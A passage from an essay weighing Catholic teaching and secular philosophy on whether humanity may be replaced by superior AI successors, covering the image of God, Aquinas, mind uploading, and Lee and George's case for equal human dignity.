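Catholic commentators have praised the documents. Esparza describes *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* as almost "a philosophical alarm bell for the digital age". On the blog of the Alphonsian Academy in Rome, M. Carbajo-Núñez (2026, *Quo vadis, humanitas? Human development and integral ecology*) reads the document as a contribution to thinking about development, inequality and the environment as well as AI. He agrees with Pope Francis that none of these can go well "without an adequate anthropology" (a sound view of what human beings are). The National Catholic Bioethics Center approves of the encyclical and places it in a recent series of Church warnings about transhumanism and posthumanism.

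These readers share the Church's premises, so their approval is weak evidence that the arguments would persuade anyone else. Persico's defence is stronger evidence, because he presents the pope's refusal to rank humans and machines on one scale as a strength that secular humanism lacks. The Christian transhumanists' welcome for the encyclical is also relevant, since they belong to one of the movements it criticises.

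Delio makes the most serious theological criticism, that Leo treats human nature as finished. In *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, the International Theological Commission had already answered a similar criticism. It says in a footnote that human nature is not "something fixed and static" but an inner principle that moves a person towards fulfilment. In the main text, it compares forming an identity to sewing a tailor-made suit rather than putting on a uniform.

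Like Delio, the Church's theologians believe that human beings are in a process of becoming, but they disagree with her about whether that process could ever make them something other than human. She could reply that a nature with a fixed goal is still fixed in the way that matters. That is probably right, but a fixed goal is not obviously a fault. Without a goal, nobody would have a reason to prefer one outcome of the process to another, and Delio has a goal of her own, which is love.

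The critics in InfoVaticana and Catholic Stand object to the encyclical's economics but not to its teaching on replacement. Someone could accept all their objections and still agree with Leo that nobody may replace humanity.

### What an appeal to authority can establish

The encyclical makes clear that supporting the replacement of humanity is incompatible with the pope's teaching. A Catholic who disagreed would need serious reasons and could not treat that teaching as one opinion among many. *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* does not create this kind of obligation, so a Catholic who finds its account of transhumanism unfair is free to say so, except where it repeats something the pope or a council has taught.

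The authority of a Church document also depends on its subject. *Donum Veritatis* (1990), the doctrine department's instruction on the work of theologians, admits that Church documents on contingent matters might not be free from all deficiencies. Such matters surely include forecasts about quantum processors and the likelihood that superintelligent machines will arrive soon.

None of this teaching is irreformable, and the Church has revised its teaching before, so an advocate of replacing humanity might hope that it will do so again. In 2018 Francis changed the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its doctrine, to say that the death penalty is inadmissible, because he thought human dignity forbade the state to kill even the guilty. Allowing people to give up the innocent for the sake of better beings would be a change in the opposite direction.

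People outside the Church have no reason to believe something just because a pope said it. Arguing that humans have inherent dignity because the Church teaches it, and that the Church is reliable because God guides it, would not persuade someone who doubts that God exists. Outsiders can still assess each of the documents' arguments separately. Several don't depend on faith, including the questions in *Dignitas Personae* about who decides what counts as an improvement and the Commission's worry about institutions that depend on common needs, but the claim that Christ has already included every possible "post" depends heavily on it.

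The Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members, and its leaders have now told them not to consent to humanity's replacement. This matters to non-Catholics too, because Sutton and others who want the change to be voluntary would have to take that instruction into account. It is unclear how many Catholics would follow it, since large numbers ignore the Church's ban on contraception.

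## The theological argument from the image of God

The Church's account of human worth goes back to Genesis 1:26–28. In these verses, God says "Let us make man in our image, after our likeness", creates human beings male and female, and tells them to fill the earth and rule over its other creatures. The writer never explains what the image is, and the verses do not mention intelligence or any test that people must pass.

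In Genesis 9:6, God forbids murder because he made man in his own image. By then Adam has disobeyed, Cain has killed his brother, and God has sent a flood to punish human wickedness, so the writer evidently believed that people keep the image however badly they behave. God also demands the murderer's death in this verse, so it does not protect every life, but it does not permit anyone to kill the innocent for the sake of someone better.

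In Psalm 8, a poet looks at the moon and stars and wonders why God should care about human beings. He answers that God has made them a little lower than the angels (the Hebrew word can also mean God) and put everything under their feet. The International Theological Commission quotes the psalm as an example of how human greatness and limits belong together. In the Commission's translation, the poet assumes that greater beings exist and is not troubled by this.

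Theologians build the following argument on these texts:

1. God made human beings in his image.
2. Every human being has this image, whatever their abilities, and nobody can take it away.
3. It is wrong to kill or discard innocent beings who have it for the sake of someone else.
4. The arrival of more capable beings would not remove it from anyone.
5. It would therefore be wrong to give up human beings for the sake of more capable successors.

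Whether steps 2 and 4 are true depends on what the image is, and the Hebrew gives only limited help. *Tselem*, "image", suggests a concrete object, such as a statue, while *demut*, "likeness", refers to a looser resemblance. Amo Usanos and Farrugia (2026), in *Technology and Theology, as Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age*, think that the biblical writer was inviting people to contemplate humanity more than defining it. They also set out three readings of the image that the theologian and computer scientist Noreen Herzfeld distinguished: a capacity people have, a task they perform, and a relationship in which they stand.

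### A capacity such as reason

Many early Christian theologians identified the image of God with reason. In Genesis, God sets human beings apart from the animals, and reason seems to be the biggest difference between them. But Theo-Puzzles' *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* (2022) points out that programmers have given machines several abilities that people once regarded as signs of human rationality, such as recognising faces, summarising texts and playing chess.

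If the image of God came in degrees according to reasoning ability, a machine that reasoned better than people would be more in God's image than any of us. A brilliant physicist would have more of the image than a farmer, and a newborn would have hardly any. An AI successionist could then quote Genesis to argue that the machine should succeed us. This makes the capacity reading the most vulnerable of the three to this argument, at least when it is used to rank beings by ability.

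In *Question 93. The end or term of the production of man*, part of the *Summa Theologiae* translated on New Advent, Thomas Aquinas held that men and women both have the image of God in its principal sense, but that only men have it in a secondary sense. Following Augustine, he also said that in people without the use of reason the image may be so clouded "as almost to amount to nothing".

The theologian Mary McClintock Fulkerson has proposed giving up positive definitions of the image of God because they tend to exclude someone. According to *When Time Is of the Essence*, she would keep only provisional reminders of what the image is not. This would prevent anyone from using the image to rank people, but would also leave theologians with very little to say about whether a machine could have it.

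Aquinas's own account contains a better defence. He thought the image belongs to everyone because every human mind has a natural aptitude for knowing and loving God. A sleeping mathematician still has the kind of mind that can do mathematics, and a baby has the kind of mind that can know God. Aquinas also denied that the image is found in the part of reason that deals with temporal things. On his account, a machine that could do every job in the economy would be no closer to having the image unless it could also know and love God.

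Others have tried to save the capacity reading by looking for something that machines cannot do. Dorobantu (2022), who works on theology and AI at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, warns that this could become a "theology of the gaps". The phrase adapts an old complaint about believers who use God to explain whatever science has not yet explained, and so have to retreat whenever it advances. A theologian who had based human worth on skill at chess would have needed another basis in 1997, when a computer beat the world champion.

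### A task of stewardship

Ancient kings in Egypt and Mesopotamia sometimes called themselves the image of a god. Many biblical scholars think that the writer of Genesis gave this royal title to all human beings, because the command to rule the animals follows immediately. On this reading, to be made in God's image is to serve as God's deputy on earth.

A machine might care for creation better than humanity, which has driven species extinct and stripped hillsides bare. An owner whose steward had such a record would probably look for another one. But only the owner, in this case God, may replace the steward. Even if a neighbour would farm the estate better, the steward may not give it away and the neighbour may not take it. Machines becoming powerful would not show that God had appointed them, as an advocate could suggest, because the same reasoning would imply that God has appointed every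 successful tyrant.

People also have a reason not to hand over the task voluntarily. The Second Vatican Council said in *Gaudium et Spes* that someone who works changes himself as well as the world. A father who does his daughter's homework may get her a better mark, but she learns nothing from it. Anna Su makes a related point in *The Pope’s love letter to humanity at the dawn of AI*, published in The Immanent Frame. Aquinas held that people form virtues through repeated action, so if AI made our decisions we would have fewer occasions to become prudent, patient or brave. This leaves room for using AI as an adviser, but it counts against letting a wise machine run the planet while people watch, even if the forests did well.

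Even if machines are left aside, the stewardship reading has trouble accounting for people who cannot govern, such as babies and people with advanced dementia. Its defenders can say that humanity governs as a group. But Genesis 9:6 forbids murdering any individual because humans are made in God's image, and a task that belongs to the whole species does not obviously explain why each member is protected.

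### A relationship with God

The Swiss Protestant theologian Karl Barth noticed that the words "male and female he created them" come directly after the mention of God's image. He concluded that being in God's image means being in relationship with God and with other people. Herzfeld uses this reading to argue that AI is bound to disappoint anyone who hopes for an "I-Thou" relationship with it, in which each side meets the other as a person and not as a thing to use.

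Suppose a machine related to people so convincingly that a lonely man felt loved by it. Whether he was in a relationship would depend on whether the machine was someone who could love him, and convincing behaviour cannot settle that. If it was, the relational reading would give no reason to deny that it bore the image of God. If the image consisted in being good at relationships, the reading would also rank human beings, because charming people would have more of the image than shy people, and someone in a coma might have none.

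The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters avoids this problem by basing the image on what God does. In a 2025 passage that Amo Usanos and Farrugia quote, he says human beings have the image because God has promised them an everlasting relationship, not because of their reason, freedom or even love. God can keep a promise to a baby who knows nothing about it. Peters accepts that no inborn quality then distinguishes us from other animals or from "artificially constructed creatures".

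Peters's version is the least vulnerable to progress in AI because it rests on God's promise, which no invention could cancel. For the same reason, nobody can check it by studying people or machines, since neither can show whether God made that promise.

Dorobantu describes a fourth reading, which places the image in the future, in the ideal relationship with God that human beings have not yet reached. On this reading, human beings themselves are meant to reach that relationship, so it differs from the claim that humanity is a stage, even though the two sound a little alike.

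### Angels as superior minds

Christians have always believed in minds far superior to ours. Aquinas held that angels are, "absolutely speaking", more in God's image than human beings are, because the image consists chiefly in having an intellectual nature and angels have a more perfect one.

Aquinas allowed that humans are in some respects more like God than angels are. Humans come from other humans, as God the Son comes from God the Father, and the whole soul is present in every part of the body, as God is present throughout the world. But he thought these resemblances would not put humans in God's image if they lacked reason, since otherwise animals would be in God's image too.

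Aquinas ranked humans below angels by intellect, and AI successionists make the same comparison between humans and AI. But he did not conclude that humans should make way for angels. He taught that God made many kinds of creature because no single kind could adequately represent his goodness, so a lower kind is not an early version of a higher one. He also taught that higher beings look after lower ones and that every person has a guardian angel.

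Christians do not think that superior minds are always good. Aquinas believed that the demons kept their natural intelligence when they rebelled against God, and the Church tells people to resist them. In the *Life of Adam and Eve*, an ancient text outside the Bible, the devil refuses to honour Adam because he considers himself older and better, and God expels him from heaven for refusing.

Angels are an imperfect comparison for machines. They need no land or electricity, so they have never competed with people for resources, and people did not build them and cannot decide to stop building them. Belief in angels therefore does not help predict how competition with machines would end. But Aquinas separated worth from ability seven centuries before machines began to outperform people, which answers the suspicion that Christians did so only in response.

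### God became human

Christians believe that God the Son became a human being in Jesus, an event they call the Incarnation. In the King James translation of Hebrews 2:16, he "took not on him the nature of angels". Most modern translators think the verse means that he came to help human beings and not angels, so it supports the argument less directly than it once seemed to. But two verses earlier, the writer says that Jesus shared our flesh and blood.

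In *Whether human nature was more assumable by the Son of God* (CCEL), Aquinas asks why God would take on human nature in particular. He thinks a suitable nature must have enough dignity, meaning that it can know and love God, and must both need restoration and be capable of it. Animals fail the first condition. Angels meet the first but not the second, because those who sinned cannot be restored, so only human nature meets both.

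On this account, God chose human beings partly because they had failed, even though they were not the most impressive candidate. Richard Sutton argues instead that humanity's poor record should make people open to change. Aquinas would agree that the record is poor but see it as a reason to rescue human beings rather than replace them.

Christians also believe that Jesus rose from the dead with a human body and still has it. If so, God has permanently united himself with human nature, which makes it very hard for a Christian to see that nature as obsolete.

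The argument has limits even for someone who accepts its premises. Aquinas was explaining why God's choice was fitting, and he said that he was not limiting God's power. If a machine could know and love God, and had gone wrong in a way that God could repair, it would seem to meet both of Aquinas's conditions. The Incarnation gives Christians a reason to deny that humanity is obsolete, but not a reason to expect humanity to survive on Earth, because Jesus would still be human if everyone else died.

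### Becoming greater without being replaced

Aquinas's account of the image also allows for divinisation, the Christian hope of sharing in God's life. He distinguished three forms of the image. Everyone has the natural aptitude to know and love God. People who live in God's grace actually know and love him, though imperfectly, and the blessed in heaven do so perfectly.

Like the successionists, Aquinas describes a series of stages, but he thinks that one person can pass through all of them. A woman who starts with only the aptitude may herself enjoy its fulfilment in heaven. The successionists expect human beings to go through only the early stages and their successors to reach the last.

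The International Theological Commission holds that fulfilment in God "neither absorbs nor diminishes the human". It quotes Saint Paul, who compares burial to sowing, in which a living body goes into the ground and a spiritual body rises. It adds that people will still be men and women after the resurrection. In the Gospels, the risen Jesus shows his disciples the wounds from his crucifixion so they know he is the same man.

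A transhumanist might ask why a resurrected person, who no longer ages, marries or dies, should still count as human if a person changed just as much by engineers would not. The Christian answer is that someone remains the same human being because the soul continues, however much else changes. By that standard, a woman whose doctors had stopped her ageing and replaced half her organs would also be the same human being. The hope of resurrection is therefore a much clearer objection to replacing people than to changing them.

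### Why a copy of a mind would not be the person

Hans Moravec believed that a person could survive by having a robot surgeon copy their brain into a computer. The Commission worries about a similar idea, that self-awareness is a set of information which engineers could transfer to something more durable than flesh.

The Catholic objection comes from an account of the soul that Aquinas adapted from Aristotle. On this account, the soul is what organises matter into one living human being. It is neither a ghost that lives in the body nor a pattern that could run on different machines. In 2025, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education wrote that spirit and matter are not two natures joined together, but that "their union forms a single nature".

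If this is right, a brain scan records how a living person is organised, much as a plaster cast records the shape of a face. A computer running the scan might talk like the patient and claim to remember her childhood, but she would not be in it, and she would have died when the surgeon destroyed her brain.

People who do not believe in souls can reach a similar conclusion. Suppose the surgeon scans the patient without harming her and then starts the program. She is still on the table, so the program cannot be her, and killing her afterwards would not turn it into her. Defenders of uploading sometimes reply that she would have branched into two people, each a continuation of her. That reply is coherent, but it would not comfort the woman on the table if the surgeon were then about to kill her.

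The Church also teaches that the soul survives death and waits for the resurrection without a body, which complicates the matter. Aquinas regarded a soul in this condition as incomplete, and in his commentary on Paul he wrote "my soul is not I". Catholic philosophers still disagree about whether the person exists during the wait or only the soul does. The unity of body and soul therefore allows something of a person to outlast the body, but copying information is still not enough to carry the person over.

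Some Christians have a view of the soul much closer to Moravec's. John Polkinghorne, a physicist who became an Anglican priest, described the soul as an information-bearing pattern, which God will remember after death and embody again. Someone who accepts this cannot object to uploading by arguing that a person is more than a pattern. They would have to argue that engineers could never capture enough of the pattern, or that only God can restore a person from it.

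### Could a machine be in the image of God?

Aquinas said that an image must be copied from what it resembles. Two eggs look alike, but neither is an image of the other because neither was copied from the other. A copy must also resemble its original in the right way. Footprints show that an animal has passed, and ashes show that there was a fire, but Aquinas called these mere "traces". By this test, a machine that produced clever answers without understanding them would be something like a footprint of the human mind. If it did understand, and could know and love God, it would be hard to deny that it had the image of God.

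Aquinas would probably have denied that engineers could build such a machine, because he thought that only God can create an intellectual soul. But Catholics also believe that God creates the soul of every child that parents conceive. The mathematician Alan Turing made this comparison in 1950, when he suggested that people who build thinking machines might, like parents, be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates". Turing did not take theological arguments very seriously, but this one shows that a believer cannot rule out a machine with a soul merely because humans built it.

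Recent theologians disagree about whether machines can be made in the image of God. Haecker, writing for the William Temple Foundation as a doctoral student at Cambridge, argues that they may be. Xu (2026), in *The Imago Dei*, connects the image with the stories of how God deals with human beings and how people treat others. Xu also connects it with something inside the human person, body and soul together, that moves people to live out those stories. This account seems to exclude machines because it is about human persons.

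Amo Usanos and Farrugia say that AI has no intentionality of its own, meaning that its states are not about anything in the way a thought is, though they think it still shapes what people notice and look for. Present systems may lack intentionality, but Amo Usanos and Farrugia also want theologians to resist any fixed definition of the image of God. Without one, it is difficult to rule out that a future machine could have that image.

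Dorobantu, in *Human-Level, but Non-Humanlike*, expects that a machine with human-level intelligence would probably be very unlike a human being. He takes the areas where AI struggles as a strong clue that humans are distinctive because of their relationships. The prediction is plausible, because a mind that never had a mother, an illness or a fear of death might care about very different things. The clue is less reliable, because it depends on what AI is bad at now and could disappear as AI improves. Dorobantu himself saw this danger in a theology of the gaps.

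### Why the Church denies that present AI understands

The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education write that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think". They give three main reasons. Researchers judge a machine's intelligence by whether its answers are suitable, regardless of how it produces them. Present systems work by computation and statistical inference. These systems also have no body, whereas human intelligence grows through sensations, emotions and encounters with other people. Leo XIV likewise says in his encyclical that such systems "do not understand what they produce".

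A machine could indeed give the right answer without understanding it. This is a reason to doubt that it has a mind, but it doesn't prove that it lacks one. Nor does the fact that machines compute, since neurons work by electricity and chemistry and people still think. Someone who believes that thought requires an immaterial soul will see a difference between the two cases, but then the argument rests mainly on that belief.

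The lack of a body is a weak reason for the Church to deny that machines understand, because it teaches that angels have no bodies and understand a great deal. The departments could reply that an angel is a spirit, while a machine is neither a spirit nor a living body. That reply is consistent, but it again relies on a belief about what can have a mind. A robot with cameras and touch sensors would also have a body of sorts.

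The Immanent Frame reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who spoke at the Vatican's presentation of the encyclical, said researchers are finding functional equivalents of human emotions inside advanced AI models. A functional equivalent of fear would be an internal state that affects the machine's behaviour much as fear affects ours. The machine might have such a state and feel nothing, so Olah's remark does not refute the pope, but it does make it harder to dismiss the machine's emotional language as mere imitation of text. The same article mentions the political writer Yuval Levin's criticism that the encyclical defines AI too narrowly and dismissively to deal with how much the technology could change the world.

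The Church may have left itself room to revise its view of AI's limits. The departments say that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships, and "currently" suggests that this might change. But in the same note they also describe AI as confined to a logical-mathematical framework that imposes "inherent limitations", which sounds more permanent.

If the Church turned out to be wrong and a machine did understand and feel, human beings would still have God's image, just as they have it alongside the angels. On the capacity reading, the machine would also have the image if it could know and love God. On Peters's reading, it would have the image if God had promised it a relationship. Deleting it for convenience might then be something like murder, and owning it something like slavery. Christians would have to treat it as a neighbour rather than a thing, but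 it would still have no right to displace humanity.

The Church would have to stop claiming that humans are the only beings on earth with minds of this kind, and stop dismissing successors as empty imitations. Genesis 9:6 would then forbid people and machines to murder one another, but it would not settle how they should share scarce land and energy.

### Which premises require faith

Christians believe on faith that God made human beings in his image, promised them an everlasting relationship, became one of them in Jesus, and will raise them from the dead. Nobody can establish these claims by observation. Jews also believe that God made human beings in his image, but they do not accept the Incarnation, so they can use the argument from Genesis but not the one from Jesus's human nature.

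The existence of God and the immortality of the soul are less clear cases. The Catholic Church teaches that people can know by reason that God exists, and Aquinas thought he could prove that the soul survives death. Many philosophers reject those arguments, so an unbeliever can reasonably doubt them. Even a successful proof that God exists would not show that he cares more about human beings than about stars.

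Several smaller points do not depend on faith. An atheist can agree that being cleverer does not entitle anyone to another person's house, that a copy of a woman is not the woman, and that a machine that converses convincingly does not necessarily feel anything. Most atheists also think it wrong to kill innocent people for the benefit of others. But they cannot explain this by saying God made those people in his image, so if they believe every human being has equal worth whatever their abilities, they need some other reason.

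## The philosophical argument for inherent dignity

Philosophers who defend equal human worth without appealing to revelation often start from Boethius's definition of a person as an individual substance of a rational nature. Boethius, a Christian philosopher and Roman statesman, devised it early in the sixth century for a theological dispute, to explain how Christ could be one person with both a divine and a human nature. A substance here is a thing that exists in its own right and remains the same thing while its features change. A dog is a substance, but its colour and bark are not. A thing's nature is what makes it the kind of thing it is.

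By this definition, a woman is still a person while she is asleep and not reasoning. An unbeliever can use the definition because it does not mention God, and an extraterrestrial could meet it because it does not mention human beings.

Immanuel Kant added the idea that persons are irreplaceable. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity, and that only what has a price can be replaced by an equivalent. A new kettle makes up for a broken one, but having another child, even a cleverer one, does not make up for the death of the first. Anyone who says that humanity should give way because something better is available treats humanity as if it had a price.

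Kant attributed dignity to all rational beings because they can act on moral reasons and not only on their desires. As a young man he had speculated that the inhabitants of Saturn were much more intelligent than we are, but nothing in his later theory would give them more dignity. According to *What Is Human Dignity*, an essay from the conservative American institute ISI, Kant agreed with transhumanists that there is nothing dignified about being at the mercy of the body, but he thought people were already free without technology. His account does not explain why a newborn baby, who cannot act on moral reasons, would have dignity.

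### From unequal abilities to equal worth

Patrick Lee and Robert P. George, two American Catholic philosophers, tried to close this gap in an essay for the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush. Lee and George (2008), in *The Nature and Basis of Human Dignity*, argue as follows, without relying on scripture:

1. People may use and kill some living things but not others, so something about a being must give it full moral worth.
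2. Abilities such as reasoning, self-awareness and feeling pleasure come in degrees.
3. If full moral worth depended on an ability, it would come in degrees too, and some people would be worth more than others.
4. But all human beings have equal basic worth.
5. Worth must therefore depend on something that does not come in degrees, namely the kind of being one is.
6. The kind that matters is a being with a rational nature, meaning a natural capacity for conceptual thought and free choice, even if it cannot use that capacity yet or can no longer use it.
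7. Every human being has a rational nature for as long as he or she lives.
8. All human beings therefore have equal dignity, and nobody can lose it.

The table applies this to four cases, and divides the machine's case in two.

| | Ability to reason now | Worth if it depends on present ability | Worth according to Lee and George |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | Almost none | Lower than a pig's | Full |
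| Healthy adult | Considerable | High | Full |
| Person with advanced dementia | Little, and declining | Low, and falling | Full |
| Superintelligent machine with a rational nature | Far beyond any human's | Highest of all | Full |
| Superintelligent machine that only imitates reasoning | None, despite its results | None, if imitation does not count | Not that of a person |

A newborn cannot reason yet, but she is already developing into someone who can. Dementia stops a man from using his capacity to reason, but it does not turn him into another kind of being. A healthy adult's worth does not rise when she finishes a degree.

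The machine is harder to judge. Lee and George say that we would owe full respect to rational beings from another planet, so being human is enough for dignity but is not necessary. A machine would have to meet both halves of Boethius's definition. It would need a rational nature, so that it really understood and chose, and it would have to be an individual substance, not just parts that somebody had arranged.

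The argument borrows its categories from Aristotle, who discussed what would happen if a buried wooden bed sprouted. It would grow as wood and not as a bed, because an artefact has no nature of its own beyond that of its materials. This reasoning is convincing for a bed, but less so for a machine that maintained itself and set its own aims. It would also be hard to say how many individuals there were if one program ran on a thousand computers at once.

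Lee and George base dignity on having a rational nature, which a being either has or lacks. If a machine did have such a nature, it would have the same dignity as a newborn, however fast it thought. This answers Persico's warning in Persuasion that anyone who bases dignity on reason gives the more intelligent machine a stronger claim.

The argument rests on the premise that all human beings have equal worth, which an advocate of successors might deny. Lee and George reply by describing what denying it would imply. They mainly criticize Peter Singer, who bases moral consideration on the capacity to suffer and enjoy. They say that if a child had a toothache and a young rat had a slightly worse one, Singer's theory would require us to treat the rat. They also quote the philosopher Richard Arneson's remark that a creative genius has richer interests than an average person, just as a human has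 richer interests than a baboon. So anyone who ranks successors above humans because successors' lives would be richer must be prepared to rank living people in the same way.

Lee and George also argue that value belongs to the person rather than to the person's qualities. If people were mere vehicles for intelligence or happiness, it would be acceptable to kill a child whenever this allowed the parents to have two more. They add that real love for someone lasts as long as that person exists, whatever qualities he loses. The example of the child is powerful and applies directly to the plan to replace people with happier minds. The argument from love is weaker, since a man may love his old dog in the same way.

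They defend the choice of rationality partly by appealing to consistency. Someone who pursues her own plans expects other rational beings, unlike the weather, to respect them. It would therefore be unreasonable of her not to respect theirs. This argument explains well why people who can reason owe each other respect, but less well why they owe the same respect to a newborn, who cannot yet respect anyone's plans.

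### Spaemann on persons, MacIntyre on dependence

The German Catholic philosopher Robert Spaemann approached the newborn's case differently in *Persons* (1996), denying that a something can gradually become a someone. A mother talks to her baby as a person already, not as a thing she is training to become one, and the baby learns to speak because she talks to it this way. Adults also say "I was born in March", although the baby born in March could not yet say "I".

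Spaemann held that people enter the community of persons by being born into the human family, not by passing a test set by existing members. If members could set such a test, he thought, human rights would be favours that the powerful could refuse. Humans would be in serious danger of losing those rights if more capable successors ever set the test.

*Constructing Moral Equality* takes nearly the opposite view. It proposes that equality is part of a status people confer on one another, rather than resting on a property inside each of them. This avoids the need to find a property that all humans share equally. But people can withdraw a status they have conferred, and successors might never confer it on us. A defender could reply that successors would have good moral reasons to confer it. Our protection would then depend on those reasons, and we would still need to know what they were.

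Spaemann's account is less helpful about machines. He allowed that if the adults of another species, perhaps porpoises, were typically rational and self-aware, we should regard all its members as persons. But machines have no parents and belong to no species in his sense. If a machine did turn out to be a person, his test, which relies on birth, would wrongly exclude it.

Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish-born philosopher who became a Catholic in middle age, thought moral philosophers had paid too much attention to independent adults. Church Life Journal's *MacIntyre's Philosophy of Mercy's Clandestine Work in a Secular World* describes this as a critique of the whole Western tradition for neglecting disability, vulnerability and dependence. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), MacIntyre argued that nobody becomes an independent reasoner alone. Parents and teachers care for children who can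 give little back, and most people need such care again when ill or old. He therefore considered the flourishing of the least independent people "an important index of the flourishing of the whole community" (quoted on the website For Work / Against Work).

MacIntyre's argument is a good reason not to admire a mind merely because it needs nobody. It also gives people who have received care a reason to care for others who cannot do the same for them. But a machine that was complete from the start would not owe anyone for such care, so the argument would give it less reason to look after us than it gives us to look after one another.

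MacIntyre nevertheless distrusted the word "dignity". According to *MacIntyre on human dignity* (Feser, 2021), he told an audience at the University of Notre Dame that the idea of a dignity everyone has and nobody can lose became common only after the Second World War. He thought the people who framed it had deliberately left it vague so that people who disagreed about almost everything else could endorse it. He preferred the account he found in Aquinas and the twentieth-century philosopher Charles De Koninck. They held that human dignity comes from our purpose, which is to know and love God, and that people lose it when they turn away from that purpose.

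This view would be dangerous in the debate about successors, because if people can lose their dignity by behaving badly, humanity's terrible record could count against its claim to go on existing. MacIntyre answered that justice protects the wicked even when dignity does not, so nobody may torture even a Goebbels. Feser prefers a reply that the philosopher John O'Callaghan made from the audience, that a sinner fails to live up to his dignity but does not lose it. A sinner still has a human nature and the purpose that goes with it. This reply is more consistent with the Church's distinction between ontological and moral dignity.

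### Is "dignity" a useless word?

The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin (2003) complained in *Dignity is a useless concept* that appeals to dignity are either vague restatements of more precise ideas or mere slogans. She thought respect for persons and their autonomy, meaning their right to make their own decisions, was enough. Five years later, the psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the volume that contains Lee and George's essay.

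In *The Stupidity of Dignity*, Pinker objects that standards of dignity vary with time and place, that people willingly trade dignity for other goods, as they do when they have a colonoscopy, and that despots invoke dignity to demand respect. He also finds that contributors to the volume contradict one another, with some saying that slavery takes away a person's dignity and others saying that nothing can.

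An article in Public Discourse, a conservative online journal, replies that autonomy has the same faults. People disagree about what it requires, soldiers give some of it up when they enlist, and drug users harm themselves by exercising it. This shows at most that both words are troublesome. The article's better answer to the contradictions, taken from the bioethicist Daniel Sulmasy, is that slavery destroys a person's flourishing and lowers others' esteem for him but does not change his intrinsic worth. Most of Pinker's examples concern composure and social standing, which people can gain or lose. Lee and George made a similar distinction in the volume he was reviewing.

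Autonomy also cannot replace dignity in the way Macklin wanted. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* points out that if respecting people meant only respecting their autonomy, voluntary slavery and dire poverty would not be wrong in themselves. Pinker bases the principle of autonomy on the claim that all humans have the same minimum capacity to suffer, prosper, reason and choose. That is already a theory of equal worth, and it does not fit a newborn, who cannot yet reason or choose.

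Macklin and Pinker are right that the word "dignity" proves nothing by itself. Feser, who opposes abortion and euthanasia, admits that shouting "human dignity!" does nothing to justify his views. Adults who do not want machines to replace them already have a good objection based on autonomy, so inherent dignity matters more for people who cannot object.

Ryan (2026), in *Dignity as recognition respect*, shows how unclear the word can be in such cases. British judges decided that three infants with devastating brain damage should be allowed to die with dignity. Yet some of the usual grounds of dignity, such as the capacity for reason, were absent in these infants, and the rest, such as membership of our species, were not threatened by further treatment. Ryan proposes that treating someone with dignity means giving proper weight to the morally important facts about them. This may be useful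 in a hospital, but Ryan deliberately leaves open which facts are important, so Sutton and the pope could both accept the account and still disagree.

### Does the kind of being settle its worth?

Singer denies that belonging to a kind has any moral importance in itself, and the Oxford philosopher Jeff McMahan argues against the idea in *Our Fellow Creatures* (2005). He considers human beings whose mental capacities and potential are no greater than an animal's. Many philosophers say that such people have full moral status because human beings are normally rational. McMahan replies by asking us to suppose that every human being inherits original sin and deserves hell, except for one woman whom God created without it. It would be unjust to send her to hell just because sin is normal for her kind. If we should judge her by what she is like, he argues, we should judge everyone else the same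 way.

This is a strong objection to anyone who derives an individual's worth from typical members of the species. Lee and George argue instead that each human being has the capacity for reason, even if illness or injury blocks it. A man under anaesthetic clearly fits this account. An infant born without the upper part of the brain is a much harder case, because it is difficult to say in what sense that infant has a capacity to think. Lee returned to the problem in *Having a Rational Nature as the Basis for Being a Subject* (2017) and still maintains that people with radical impairments have a rational nature.

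Lee and George refer to a "non-material aspect" as well as to genes when they describe how human beings are oriented towards thought. If the capacity for thought depends on something like a soul, McMahan asks when souls first appeared in evolution and what happens to an embryo's soul when the embryo splits into twins. The argument depends on a view of human nature that many philosophers reject, though not on the Bible. It is weakest for human beings who could never have reasoned, much stronger for newborns and people with dementia, and strongest for the billions of ordinary adults whom successors might displace.

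McMahan also unintentionally makes a point that favours Lee and George. Some philosophers say that humans should give other humans special treatment because they are related, like members of a family. McMahan observes that this would give Martians no direct reason to treat a severely impaired human better than an animal. Kinship would likewise give intelligent machines no reason to spare us, whereas an argument from rational nature would apply to any being that can follow it.

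### Did Darwin remove the support?

The American philosopher James Rachels argued in *Created From Animals* (1990) that Darwin had removed the support for human dignity without disproving it. People had believed that human beings were special because God made them in his image, or because they alone could reason. Evolution made the first belief harder to hold, and it suggested that humans differ from other animals only in degree. Rachels proposed moral individualism, the view that how we may treat an individual depends on that individual's own characteristics, not on membership of a group. McMahan adopts a modified form of this view.

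Lee and George reply that conceptual thought differs from animal perception in kind. An animal can notice that two shapes are alike, but a person can understand what a triangle is and so know something about every possible triangle. Their claim that other animals show no sign of looking beyond the here and now goes too far, since experimenters have found scrub jays storing food where they had learned to expect no breakfast. But this does not show that jays can reason about every possible case, as a person can about triangles, so the main contrast may survive.

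A gradual origin does not rule out a difference in kind. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, accepts that our mental capacities developed by degrees from those of our animal ancestors, but thinks they now differ in kind. If he is right, Darwin's theory does not refute Lee and George. It is still awkward for them, because if a rational nature is all or nothing, then at some time a child had full dignity although its parents, who were almost exactly like it, did not.

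Their test also causes trouble when they apply it to machines. Computer programs have proved general theorems since the 1950s, and if doing so showed conceptual thought, those programs would have been persons. Lee and George would presumably say the programs understood nothing. That is surely right about a program from the 1950s, but it means we cannot recognise a rational nature from results alone.

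Even if Rachels were right about everything, his conclusion would not support replacement. He wanted people to treat animals better. Under moral individualism, we should consider what each human being is like, and nearly all humans have plans, attachments and a strong wish to stay alive.

### Could successors have dignity, or more of it?

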